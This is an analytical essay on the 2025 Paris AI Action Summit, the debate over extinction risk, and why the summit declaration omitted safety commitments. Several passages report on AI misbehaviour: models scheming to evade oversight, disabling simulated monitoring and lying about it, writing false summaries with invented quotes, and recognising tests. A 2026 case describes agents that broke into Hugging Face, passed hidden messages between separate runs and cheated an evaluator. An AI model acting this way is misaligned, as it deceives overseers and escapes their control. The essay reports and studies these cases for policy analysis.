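Business leaders at the summit were more direct. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Arthur Mensch of Mistral, another former member of the AI Commission, wanted Europeans to adopt AI faster. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings, government leaders cared more about attracting data centres than about safety.

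### Where those who warned could speak

In January 2025 Bengio and his colleagues published the first full International AI Safety Report. The UK government, which provided its secretariat, expected the findings to "inform crucial discussions" in Paris. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who counts himself part of the AI safety community, writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the report was discussed in "a back room". He adds that participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels elsewhere in Paris.

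Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary is an opinion piece by a disappointed participant, but other organisations' programmes support his main point. Bengio spoke several times that week, mostly at events that others had organised around the summit.

Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI* covers his presentation of the Safety Report at the École normale supérieure shortly before the summit. He said that proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was "steadily appearing", and that people might later lose control of systems with "their own will to survive". The possibility "that humanity could disappear within 10 years" scared him most. He thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had sped up the race with the cheap and powerful model it released in January. He did not see how the world would get through this without government intervention.

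Bengio joined a panel on the science of AI safety with Nelson and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying at a Tony Blair Institute side event, according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). Fu said China had set up a network of AI safety organisations, instead of a single institute, so that everyone could take part. On the summit's second day, Bengio presented the Safety Report again, at a conference that the think tank Renaissance Numérique organised with Microsoft and others. The programme in Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies* gave him ten minutes, from 5.45 p.m.

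ENS-PSL's *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also lists Max Tegmark, who had debated LeCun in Toronto, as a speaker that day at a two-hour session on safety and security. The other listed speakers include people from the European Commission's AI Office and Canada's AI safety institute.

Both this session and Bengio's first talk were at the École normale supérieure, whose board Bouverot chaired. ENS-PSL's *AI Summit* notes that the summit's organisers had chosen the school to host events with their endorsement. So the hosts allowed people who warned of extinction to speak, but these speakers had no prominent place before the heads of government and investors at the Grand Palais.

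Nelson had a much better audience on the evening of 10 February, when she spoke to Macron, US Vice President JD Vance and other leaders at a private working dinner Macron gave at the Élysée Palace. She named three mistakes in how people think about AI. The first was to believe that its purpose is efficiency and scale, when it should be to benefit people. The second was to believe that governments have to trade safety against progress. She answered that environmental standards had led to the catalytic converter, and aviation rules to safer aircraft. The third was to suppose that AI's benefits will arrive without anyone working for them.

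Nelson defended regulation at the President's table the night before Vance publicly attacked excessive regulation. But the threats she named were discrimination, insecurity and damage to social cohesion. She praised research on aligning AI with human values and did not mention extinction or loss of control. The hosts were therefore willing to let leaders hear criticism of unregulated AI, and that criticism concerned the kinds of harm Li puts first.

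Even those harms got less attention than the summit's themes would suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of them "notably muted", although Axios reports that labour leaders did speak inside the Grand Palais about jobs. Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union expected AI to displace many millions of workers within five years. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, said that "the right conversations" were taking place. But Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks from AI that leaders needed to take far more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

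A year later it was easier to get ministers to discuss the Safety Report. In February 2026 Bengio discussed the new edition with Nelson, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute, in a session that Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises. Teo had also spoken in Paris, at the AXA reception.

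### Appointing, inviting, citing, borrowing

No sceptic seems to have held a post at the summit itself. LeCun's work for the AI Commission had ended with its report in March 2024. Jordan co-chaired the scientific conference, but the Institut Polytechnique organised it. He was also an obvious choice, as one of the most respected people in machine learning. Nelson, who sat on the steering committee, had helped to write American safeguards for AI under President Biden.

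The evidence that the hosts gave sceptics a platform is much stronger. Li had the opening keynote, LeCun had a plenary and a fireside chat, and Jordan set the tone of the conference. Bengio also had a plenary, but he appeared mostly at side events. This imbalance favoured the hosts' own message, but it does not show whether they chose the speakers for their views on extinction. There were other reasons to invite Li, LeCun and Jordan.

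In these statements, neither Bouverot nor Macron cited an eminent sceptic to counter Bengio. Bouverot did name LeCun in July 2024, but she was boasting about French talent and gave him as an example of the French researchers who go to work for American companies. She did not appeal to his opinion of risk. When she said that there was no evidence of AI escaping control, she named no scientist. Macron mentioned neither LeCun nor Li in his speech of 10 February. According to the transcript, he credited a "Monsieur Julien" with the remark that creativity remains human. The transcript is rough (it has "tips" for chips), so he may have meant Luc Julia of the AI Commission, but that is a guess, and the remark was not about danger.

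Bouverot very probably did not take the phrase "science fiction" from Li's article. She used it on 10 February, three days after the article appeared, but she had already used it about Bletchley in an interview published in early February, which she must have given some time before it was published. The previous July, she had also explained her dislike of a summit about safety. The phrase is so common that Li need not have taken it from Bouverot either.

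Li also contrasted science fiction with science, meaning evidence about what AI can do, while Bouverot contrasted it with "the real world of application", meaning products and services. A government that followed Li's version would have to look at any new evidence of loss of control, whereas Bouverot's version encourages officials to put AI to use. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who followed the opening, took the message to be that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction.

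The hosts did not adopt all of the sceptics' views. Jordan told the official conference that the race to build ever larger models would end in ruin, and LeCun advised researchers to stop working on them. Four days later, Macron celebrated €109 billion of investment and urged his audience to "rush".

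## Does "science, not science fiction" hold up as a rule for AI policy?

When Li asked governments to rely on "science, not science fiction", she chose a slogan that is hard to disagree with. People can take it in at least three ways:

1. Policy should rest on evidence.
2. Policy should deal only with AI systems that already exist.
3. Extinction by AI is fiction, so governments should ignore it.

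Almost everyone in this dispute accepts the first reading, including Bengio, who has spent years collecting evidence for governments. The second is a much stricter rule, and the third is a factual claim about AI. Neither follows from the first, because evidence can concern a system nobody has built yet, and someone can promise to respect the evidence without knowing what it will show.

Li mostly explains her phrase in the first sense, as a call for officials to learn the facts. But she has also called it hyperbole to claim that AI will end humanity, so listeners who take the phrase in the third sense have some basis for doing so.

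Philosophers call this kind of shift between two claims a "motte and bailey", after a castle whose owners retreat from an open yard to a tower when attacked. A speaker at a summit calls for "science, not science fiction", and the audience concludes that scientists have ruled out extinction. If a critic objects, the speaker can reply that she only asked for evidence. She may not be doing this on purpose. The critic can find out what she means by asking what evidence would change her mind.

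### The argument in steps

Sceptics seldom spell out how they get from the first reading to the third. Bouverot came close when she defended leaving loss of control off the agenda by saying there was no evidence of that risk today. With the missing step added, the argument is:

1. No present AI system threatens humanity's survival.
2. Policy should follow the present evidence.
3. Therefore, extinction risk should not guide policy.

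The first premise had good support when the Paris summit met. The second premise is plausible only because "present evidence" can mean either the evidence people have now or evidence about things that exist now. Officials should use the evidence they have now, but some of it is about the future.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone over Antarctica. American officials were following the science when they acted on Molina and Rowland's prediction.

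Governments also base AI policy on forecasts when those forecasts are favourable. Macron offered investors sites and faster permits for data centres because he expected future AI to be worth a great deal. If officials may act on predictions of what AI will earn, they cannot reject predictions of harm merely for being predictions, and must instead judge how good each prediction is.

Molina and Rowland's prediction was unusually good because they could describe the chemical reactions and other scientists could test them. Nobody can describe and test a comparable mechanism for extinction by AI. So the weaker conclusion that a hypothetical danger should not dominate policy still holds. The French AI Commission said much the same in 2024, but still wanted the state to test the most advanced models.

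### What the International AI Safety Report found

The *International AI Safety Report*, the fullest survey of the evidence, appeared two weeks before the summit. Its 96 experts, chaired by Bengio (2025), found "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so great.

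The experts asked whether future AI could undermine human control, and whether it would use the ability to do so. On the first question, tests of OpenAI's o1 model had found the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight. On the second, people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries in one experiment, and the system learned to write more convincing false ones, including invented quotations.

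The experts also described the weaknesses of the case for worry. Some mathematical models suggest that most goals would give a capable system a reason to evade its overseers, but important versions of these models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any lesson from its training. They also pointed out that not every loss of control would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

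Bengio had already formed his own view of the danger, but others helped choose his colleagues. Thirty governments nominated members of an advisory panel, and France nominated Guillaume Avrin of its national AI coordination office. Varoquaux, from the AI Commission, was a senior adviser. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and her British counterpart wrote in a foreword that "safety brings trust!" So the French government had a careful account of the evidence, with its own minister's name in it, when Bouverot said there was none.

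Between editions, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an October update, warned that systems able to reason step by step and work alone for longer were creating new problems for oversight. The second full edition followed in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still judged that AI could not yet cause loss of control, but they had more experiments to report:

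- Models that researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.
- Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, a key step in copying themselves outside a laboratory.
- AI agents still lost track of long tasks, though the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

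Bengio's group prepared the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) for the Seoul summit. The table follows the wording from that report to the 2026 edition.

| Edition | Present systems | Future systems |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Do not exhibit loss of control, which "remains hypothetical" in every scenario | Experts disagree, and there is little research |
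| January 2025 | Lack the capabilities, but show rudimentary versions of some | Opinions range from implausible to likely |
| February 2026 | Lack the capabilities, but show "early signs" of them | Opinions still vary greatly, and the evidence cannot settle the matter |

At the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. That exaggerates the change, since his previous edition already described experiments on deception and scheming. The evidence had grown, but nearly all of it still came from laboratories.

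One of the new findings is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for evidence. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. If a model may be able to detect a test, its good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence that it is safe. Officials could find evidence harder to get as systems become more capable.

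Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The experts recommended no particular policy, but in 2025 they warned that waiting until the danger was clear might not leave enough time to prepare if progress was extremely rapid and many systems only appeared to share their makers' goals.

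### When waiting for proof costs more

An example with invented numbers shows what the dilemma depends on. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a disaster costing €100 billion. A safety rule that would prevent it costs €2 billion and takes three years to work, because legislators have to pass it and a regulator has to hire inspectors and develop tests.

Acting now costs a government €2 billion, with a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted. If the government waits for proof, it pays for the rule only if the danger turns out to be real. If proof comes more than three years before the disaster, waiting has an expected cost of 0.05 × €2 billion, or €0.1 billion. If proof comes later, the rule arrives too late, and the expected cost is 0.05 × €100 billion, or €5 billion.

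Let *q* be the chance that proof comes too late if the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of euros, is then

0.05 × [100*q* + 2(1 − *q*)] = 0.1 + 4.9*q*.

This is more than the €2 billion cost of acting now if *q* is above about 39 percent. So a government that thinks a disaster very unlikely can still do better by acting before it has proof.

The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the rule would prevent the disaster only half the time, acting early is worthwhile only if *q* is above 79 percent. Waiting is always cheaper if the chance of disaster is 1 percent instead of 5, or if the rule costs €5 billion or more, perhaps because it delays useful medicines. Sceptics who worry about needless regulation therefore have a serious point, even if they don't dismiss the risk as science fiction.

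LeCun and Bengio disagree partly about *q*. It is low if AI advances gradually and with plenty of warning, as LeCun expects, and higher if progress is fast or systems hide what they can do.

Testing can lower *q* by producing proof earlier. If *q* is 60 percent, waiting costs €3.04 billion on average. If better testing cut *q* to 20 percent, that figure would fall to €1.08 billion, less than the cost of either acting at once or waiting without better testing. The French AI Commission wanted to spend €15 million on evaluation, and in this example even many times that amount would be worth spending. But the tests have to give earlier warning, and they may not if models recognise them.

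Replacing €100 billion with a gigantic figure would not make this calculation work for extinction, because any danger, however far-fetched, would then justify any rule. People can invent such dangers without limit, so somebody has to judge whether the probability given for a danger has any basis.

### A defence from Georgetown

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was glad that the summit had changed the subject. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he argues that the pause letter and the extinction statement had left officials embarrassed to endorse "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them. He says they therefore adopted the term "AI safety", which was vague enough to cover both hacking and the end of humanity.

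MacCarthy thought this gave the new testing institutes the wrong reputation. The British and American institutes were examining models for dangers such as cyberattacks, but their names made them sound like "hot-beds of concern about existential risk". He approved when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the summit.

MacCarthy still wants public institutes to test AI models for bias and for whether they help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking and disinformation. An institute with a clear job and broad political support may well protect people better than one that the public associates with the apocalypse. This is the most attractive version of the slogan because it gives up very little safety work.

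The rule's weakness is how it separates real risks from fictional ones. When he wrote the essay, nobody had killed people with a biological weapon made with AI, and the evidence for that risk, like the evidence for loss of control, came mostly from tests. According to the January 2025 report, an AI system in some of those tests produced better plans for making biological weapons than experts with internet access did. One company had raised its estimate of the danger from low to medium.

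That evidence was stronger than the evidence for loss of control, so MacCarthy could reasonably rank the two risks accordingly. But he would then be comparing forecasts, and he calls loss of control "far-fetched" in his essay without arguing the point. The two risks also overlap. An institute that tests whether a model can break into computers learns something about both what a criminal could do with the model and what the model could do if people lost control of it.

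### The record of failed scares

People have often predicted technological disasters that did not happen. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) argues that being able to imagine a terrible event does not make it likely. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but farmers grew far more food than he expected. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

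This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, especially those with dates. But it cannot show that extinction will not happen, because any list of past extinction predictions will contain only failed ones, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Scientists have also dealt with some scares by checking them. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, critics went to court, fearing it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. That was a scientific reason to stop worrying, but there is no such natural record for machines more capable than people, so sceptics about AI need other grounds for reassurance.

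### Floods and asteroids

Rob Reich, a colleague of Li's who criticised the summit for neglecting safety, told Stanford HAI that communities sometimes build proper defences only after a catastrophic flood, but that they don't have to learn this way. He was encouraged by one announcement at the summit, ROOST, a project offering free tools for online safety, because it combined safety with the openness that LeCun wants.

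Reich also rejected the idea that calls for safety merely protect large companies, saying it "collapses" now that DeepSeek has nearly matched the leaders at a fraction of the cost. But DeepSeek's success shows only that the large companies were not well protected. They may still have wanted protection. His flood comparison is better, because engineers do build for floods that have not happened yet, though they can use records of earlier floods to decide how high a wall should be.

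Max Tegmark made a more dramatic comparison at the summit, complaining that "asteroid denial is back in full swing", as Milmo (2025) reports in *'Engine of inequality'*. He was referring to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and journalists refuse to accept that a comet will destroy the Earth. He had already used the comparison in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), where he complained that people had responded to the danger of superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation.

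In making the comparison, Tegmark assumes what he needs to show. Astronomers can calculate a comet's path, and anyone with a telescope can check it, whereas experts who study the same evidence about AI disagree. Tegmark told Milmo that the asteroid would strike in one to five years. He based this on industry figures' predictions of when AI would match people at nearly all mental tasks, not on predictions of when it would kill them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought AI was perhaps five years from that level, said it carried "inherent risk" but expected people to get it right with enough time and care.

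"Asteroid denial" and "science fiction" thus both wrongly imply that scientists have already answered an open question. Tegmark's comparison is still an effective argument against the second reading of Li's slogan, because governments pay astronomers to search for dangerous asteroids without knowing that one is on its way.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also mentioned science fiction at the summit, but to make the opposite point from Bouverot's. In *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, he said that AI had gone from "the stuff of science fiction" to a force that was changing the world, and that people "may not even be ready for the present". An idea's first appearance in a novel is no guide to whether it will come true. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, but he also wrote about a time machine, which no one has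 built.

Guterres's remarks, however, do little to support the case for extinction risk. The dangers he named were inequality, AI's energy use, and power "in the hands of a few". He also urged governments to set up a UN scientific panel on AI "without delay".

### Was there still "no evidence" in late 2026?

The General Assembly created that panel in August 2025. It has 40 members, and its first co-chairs are Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. In September 2026 they published their first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

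Besides getting through a weak barrier, the agents passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. No human directed the individual steps. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

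Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the 2026 Safety Report's definition, control must be impossible or extremely costly to regain, and people did stop the agents. The UN panel's looser definition covers any situation in which humans cannot "reliably" direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, more carefully called the year's incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control.

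The panel gave no probability or date for anything worse. It accepted much of LeCun's explanation, since it said the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected. But its members were more worried that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to that emphasis. It argues that the panel turned a company's failure into a technical mystery and neglected an established remedy, corporate liability. It also objects to the choice of case and to how little outsiders can see of the panel's work. The paper is right that OpenAI should answer for its agents, but a company that has to pay for the damage will still need to know why its agents tried to hide what they were doing, so the two explanations are compatible.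 A fairer worry is that Bengio leads both the panel and the Safety Report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

By the end of 2026, Bouverot's "no evidence" could be defended only in the narrow sense that no AI system had permanently escaped human control. After that summer, nobody could reasonably deny that some evidence pointed towards the risk. Whether any system could escape permanently was also less certain than it had been in Paris, because the experts who answered no in February 2026 had looked only at evidence from before December 2025.

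Scientists had meanwhile made the subject part of their ordinary work. A few months after the Paris summit, Tegmark, Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. Tegmark thought the argument for safety had recovered since the summit, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on testing, secure design and assessing the risk of loss of control. A minister who promises to follow the science can no longer cite that promise as a reason to leave loss of control off the agenda, although research on a danger does not show that it is likely.

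## Did the sceptical scientists change what Paris decided?

The Paris summit ended with large promises of investment and a declaration that barely addressed the aims of the Bletchley summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Scientists who reject or play down extinction risk had spoken prominently all week, but the outcome had other plausible causes. France wanted an AI industry, the new American administration disliked regulation, and a Chinese company had just shaken the market.

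### What the declaration left out

At Bletchley in 2023, France and other governments declared that substantial risks might arise from misuse of AI or from "unintended issues of control". In Seoul six months later, they agreed to identify the thresholds at which the most advanced models would pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a study of possible international institutions, treats those thresholds as a key next step for the summits.

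The Paris declaration contains no thresholds and no plan for setting any. Fifty-eight states, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed it, according to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website. Its six priorities include narrowing digital divides and making AI "sustainable for people and the planet". The signatories also announced a platform for public interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories for its effects on jobs. They wrote three sentences on safety, in which they "commend" the earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise more work on transparency and "information integrity". They mention neither loss of control nor weapons.

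The size of the meeting may explain some of this. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, whereas France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The American think tank CSIS points out in *France's AI Action Summit* that this made consensus much harder. But China, India and France had all accepted stronger wording in 2023, and they would have given up little by repeating it.

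Earlier drafts were stronger too. In December 2024, *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey 2024) reported plans for a new forum on AI governance to which the national AI safety institutes would contribute. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey 2025) reported that in another early draft, governments promised "a clear monitoring of the progress" on the voluntary commitments. The final text included neither that promise nor any mention of the institutes.

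The weaker version was ready by 30 January 2025. Transformer published a leaked draft with that date, and its safety paragraph matches the final one word for word. The European Commission showed drafts to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted what it called the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). All the member states had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

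LeCun spoke at the scientific conference on 6 February. Li's article in the Financial Times, which called for "science, not science fiction", appeared on the 7th, and she gave her keynote on the 10th. Drafters had finished the safety paragraph in January, so none of these can have shaped it. They later made small changes, but only elsewhere in the text. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, has a sentence about mapping areas of AI governance that is missing from the final text.

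The cuts do not follow Li's priorities either. She thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms, so drafters acting on her view would probably have expanded the passages on those harms while cutting the rest. But Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February, in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, that the latest drafts were also weaker on human rights, job protection and the environment.

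### Why two countries refused to sign

The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing, the Law Gazette reported. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off (*US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). The United States had pushed to remove the wording on inclusive and ethical AI, sustainability and international frameworks, according to The Times (*UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*).

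A British spokesman said the country did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street also denied that it was following Washington, telling the BBC that "this isn't about the US" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The government also said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position" (Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*).

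That is hard to believe. American objections were already public on the Monday, when Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the country was negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force" (City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*). Someone close to the British government also told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is a different complaint from vagueness.

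The 2025 paper *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the American and British refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". This explanation fits the press reports about the Americans, but not Britain's decision to sign a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit. Britain probably had several motives, which may have included good relations with Washington.

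Whatever its private reasons, Britain publicly complained that the text did too little about security, an objection it could have made without a sceptic's advice. Some of those who fear extinction also opposed signing. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious.

### Vance's speech

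JD Vance spoke on 11 February, on his first foreign trip as vice president. He told the leaders that he would talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which had been in the title of an earlier summit. According to the Times, he set out four principles: American AI should remain the world's gold standard, governments should not regulate the industry excessively, AI should be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship.

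Much of the speech was about trade and power. Vance complained that the European Union's Digital Services Act and its privacy law, the GDPR, burdened American companies. With China's vice-premier sitting nearby, he warned governments that working with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term". He also promised that AI would never replace human beings. Most sceptics don't go that far, and LeCun expects machines to surpass people in everything.

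Vance did make one argument that resembles a sceptic's. He said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules help the public or the incumbent. Andrew Ng had made a similar accusation against large technology companies in October 2023. But the argument was common among investors in smaller firms, and the blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, traces Vance's version to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his allies. Vance had also worked in venture capital himself. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that Ng influenced him.

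Li praised Vance's speech only after he gave it, too late to influence what he said. The Times quotes her as saying that in more than a decade of hearing heads of state talk about AI, she had heard no more forceful speech about its "present 'opportunities'". She did not endorse his attack on regulation, and she continued to argue for guardrails. Still, an administration that had just scorned safety in front of world leaders could now cite praise from the summit's keynote speaker.

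### Did Washington want existential risk left out?

In his RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a report in The Times on the summit's first day. It said the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for a Brussels think tank, lists the same three objections but may rely on the same report. The later Times article on the refusals does not list existential risk among the wording the Americans disliked. The claim is plausible, given what Vance said the next day, but it seems to rest on one newspaper story.

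If the story is true, the hosts turned down two of the three American demands, even though accepting them might have won a signature that Macron badly wanted. The final declaration refers several times to the United Nations and its programmes, and it welcomes the energy observatory. The hosts met only the demand about existential risk, a danger that Bouverot had already dismissed. They may have done so before anyone asked, since the January draft does not mention existential risk either.

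American pressure could more easily explain why the drafters dropped the promise to monitor companies' commitments and the role for the safety institutes. The institutes were still in the plans in mid-December, and Donald Trump took office on 20 January, ten days before the leaked draft. Drafters who wanted his signature had a reason to remove anything that looked like Joe Biden's policy. But if that was their aim, it is odd that they kept "inclusive and sustainable" in the title. Before the summit opened, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's safety institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests.

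Pressure from Trump's government cannot explain the choices France made in 2024, when Biden was still president. By July of that year, Bouverot was explaining in Washington why the word "safety" had been dropped from the summit's name. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an academic analysis of how AI executives and officials talk, cites technological, commercial and political forces as the causes of the turn from safety to action. It describes the summit as lending international support to the new American stance, but France had changed course before the United States did.

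### What France wanted before Trump and DeepSeek

French policy had taken this direction before the AI Commission wrote its report. Macron launched a national AI strategy in 2018, five years before the extinction statement. In November 2023, negotiators in Brussels were trying to finish the European Union's AI Act. France, supported by Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, which underlie systems such as ChatGPT, and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead.

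The Carnegie Endowment writes that France "almost sank" the law by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful systems. The negotiators agreed in December to keep binding duties for such models, so France lost part of the argument. Its opposition is still strong evidence of what the government wanted four months before the Commission reported.

Many critics think the French government wanted what Mistral wanted. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom thezvi quotes, suggests the summit may have gone as it did because Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, used to work with Macron. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw the same pattern in the AI Act negotiations and called it regulatory capture. O had been Macron's minister for digital affairs, but that doesn't show that Mistral dictated the policy. A government that hoped to have one French company among the world leaders in AI would have wanted to protect it even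 without much lobbying.

France also took its own position at Bletchley that November, emphasising AI's benefits. The AI Commission later presented this emphasis as a diplomatic advantage.

The Commission's report came too late to cause France's position, but LeCun could still have influenced officials in private before the AI Act dispute. In Paris in June 2023, he had ridiculed the idea of extinction risk, and in September the government appointed him to the Commission, together with O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

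As host, France was then free to choose the programme. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from January 2025, had recommended keeping the governance of advanced AI as the main subject, or at least giving it its own track. France could have accepted the second option and still held its sessions on jobs and culture. In a follow-up, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) complain that the summits still depend on "host-driven agendas". Bengio is one of the follow-up's many co-authors, so it comes partly from the side that lost in Paris, but nobody seriously disputes that hosts choose the programme.

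France used its freedom to attract money. Just before the summit, Neuillé (2025) wrote in *From Safety To Action* that Macron hoped to promote French leadership on AI in Europe and beyond. Macron announced €109 billion in private investment for France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with €200 billion for Europe. According to CSIS, more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission added €50 billion. These are pledges, and the two totals may overlap.

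Within hours of von der Leyen's speech, the European Commission also dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, Hersey reports. That law would have helped people claim compensation for damage caused by AI, so dropping it did not help those who put present harms first. Competition explains the decision better than any opinion about extinction. Scott concluded in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers worldwide.

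### DeepSeek and the case for open models

DeepSeek released its cheap and powerful R1 model in January 2025. The Journal reported that by the end of the month DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded on Apple's American store. Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that Europeans briefly thought they had a chance to compete.

In an interview with Stanford HAI, Rob Reich of Stanford counts DeepSeek, which he compares to a flash flood, among three causes of the turn away from safety, alongside French ambition and the open-source movement. The comparison describes the mood in February well, but by then the summit had been called the Action Summit for more than six months. The data centre investments were probably also under way before DeepSeek's release, since investors rarely arrange projects worth tens of billions of euros in three weeks.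 DeepSeek probably made leaders more eager to build and more afraid of falling behind. It may also have affected the final drafts, since it was released in the same weeks that Trump returned to office.

The open-source movement is the explanation closest to LeCun's views. In the declaration, governments describe their actions as "focusing on open AI models", a phrase that was already in the January draft. LeCun had campaigned for open models for years and did so again at the scientific conference. But Mistral also published open-weight models, and in July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment had identified openness as part of the French vision. India, the co-chair, had its own open-source projects, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open systems at the summit. Chinese companies were also releasing open models. With so many governments and companies in favour, the declaration would probably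 have included the phrase without LeCun.

The table sets each explanation against the dates.

| Possible cause | When it began | What it could explain | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| French plans for an AI industry | Strategy from 2018, AI Act dispute in November 2023 | The summit's name and agenda, and the investment drive | The American and British refusals |
| Support for open models | Before 2023 | The declaration's praise of open models | Why governments dropped the monitoring of safety commitments |
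| Trump's government | Elected November 2024, in office from 20 January 2025 | The American refusal, and perhaps late cuts to the text | The change of name and agenda in 2024 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | The urgency about investment | The change of name and agenda in 2024 |
| LeCun's scepticism | In public by June 2023 | Possibly some of the confidence with which France played down the risk | The refusals and most of the investment |
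| Li's article and keynote | 7 and 10 February 2025 | Some of the summit's public message | The safety paragraph, finished by 30 January |

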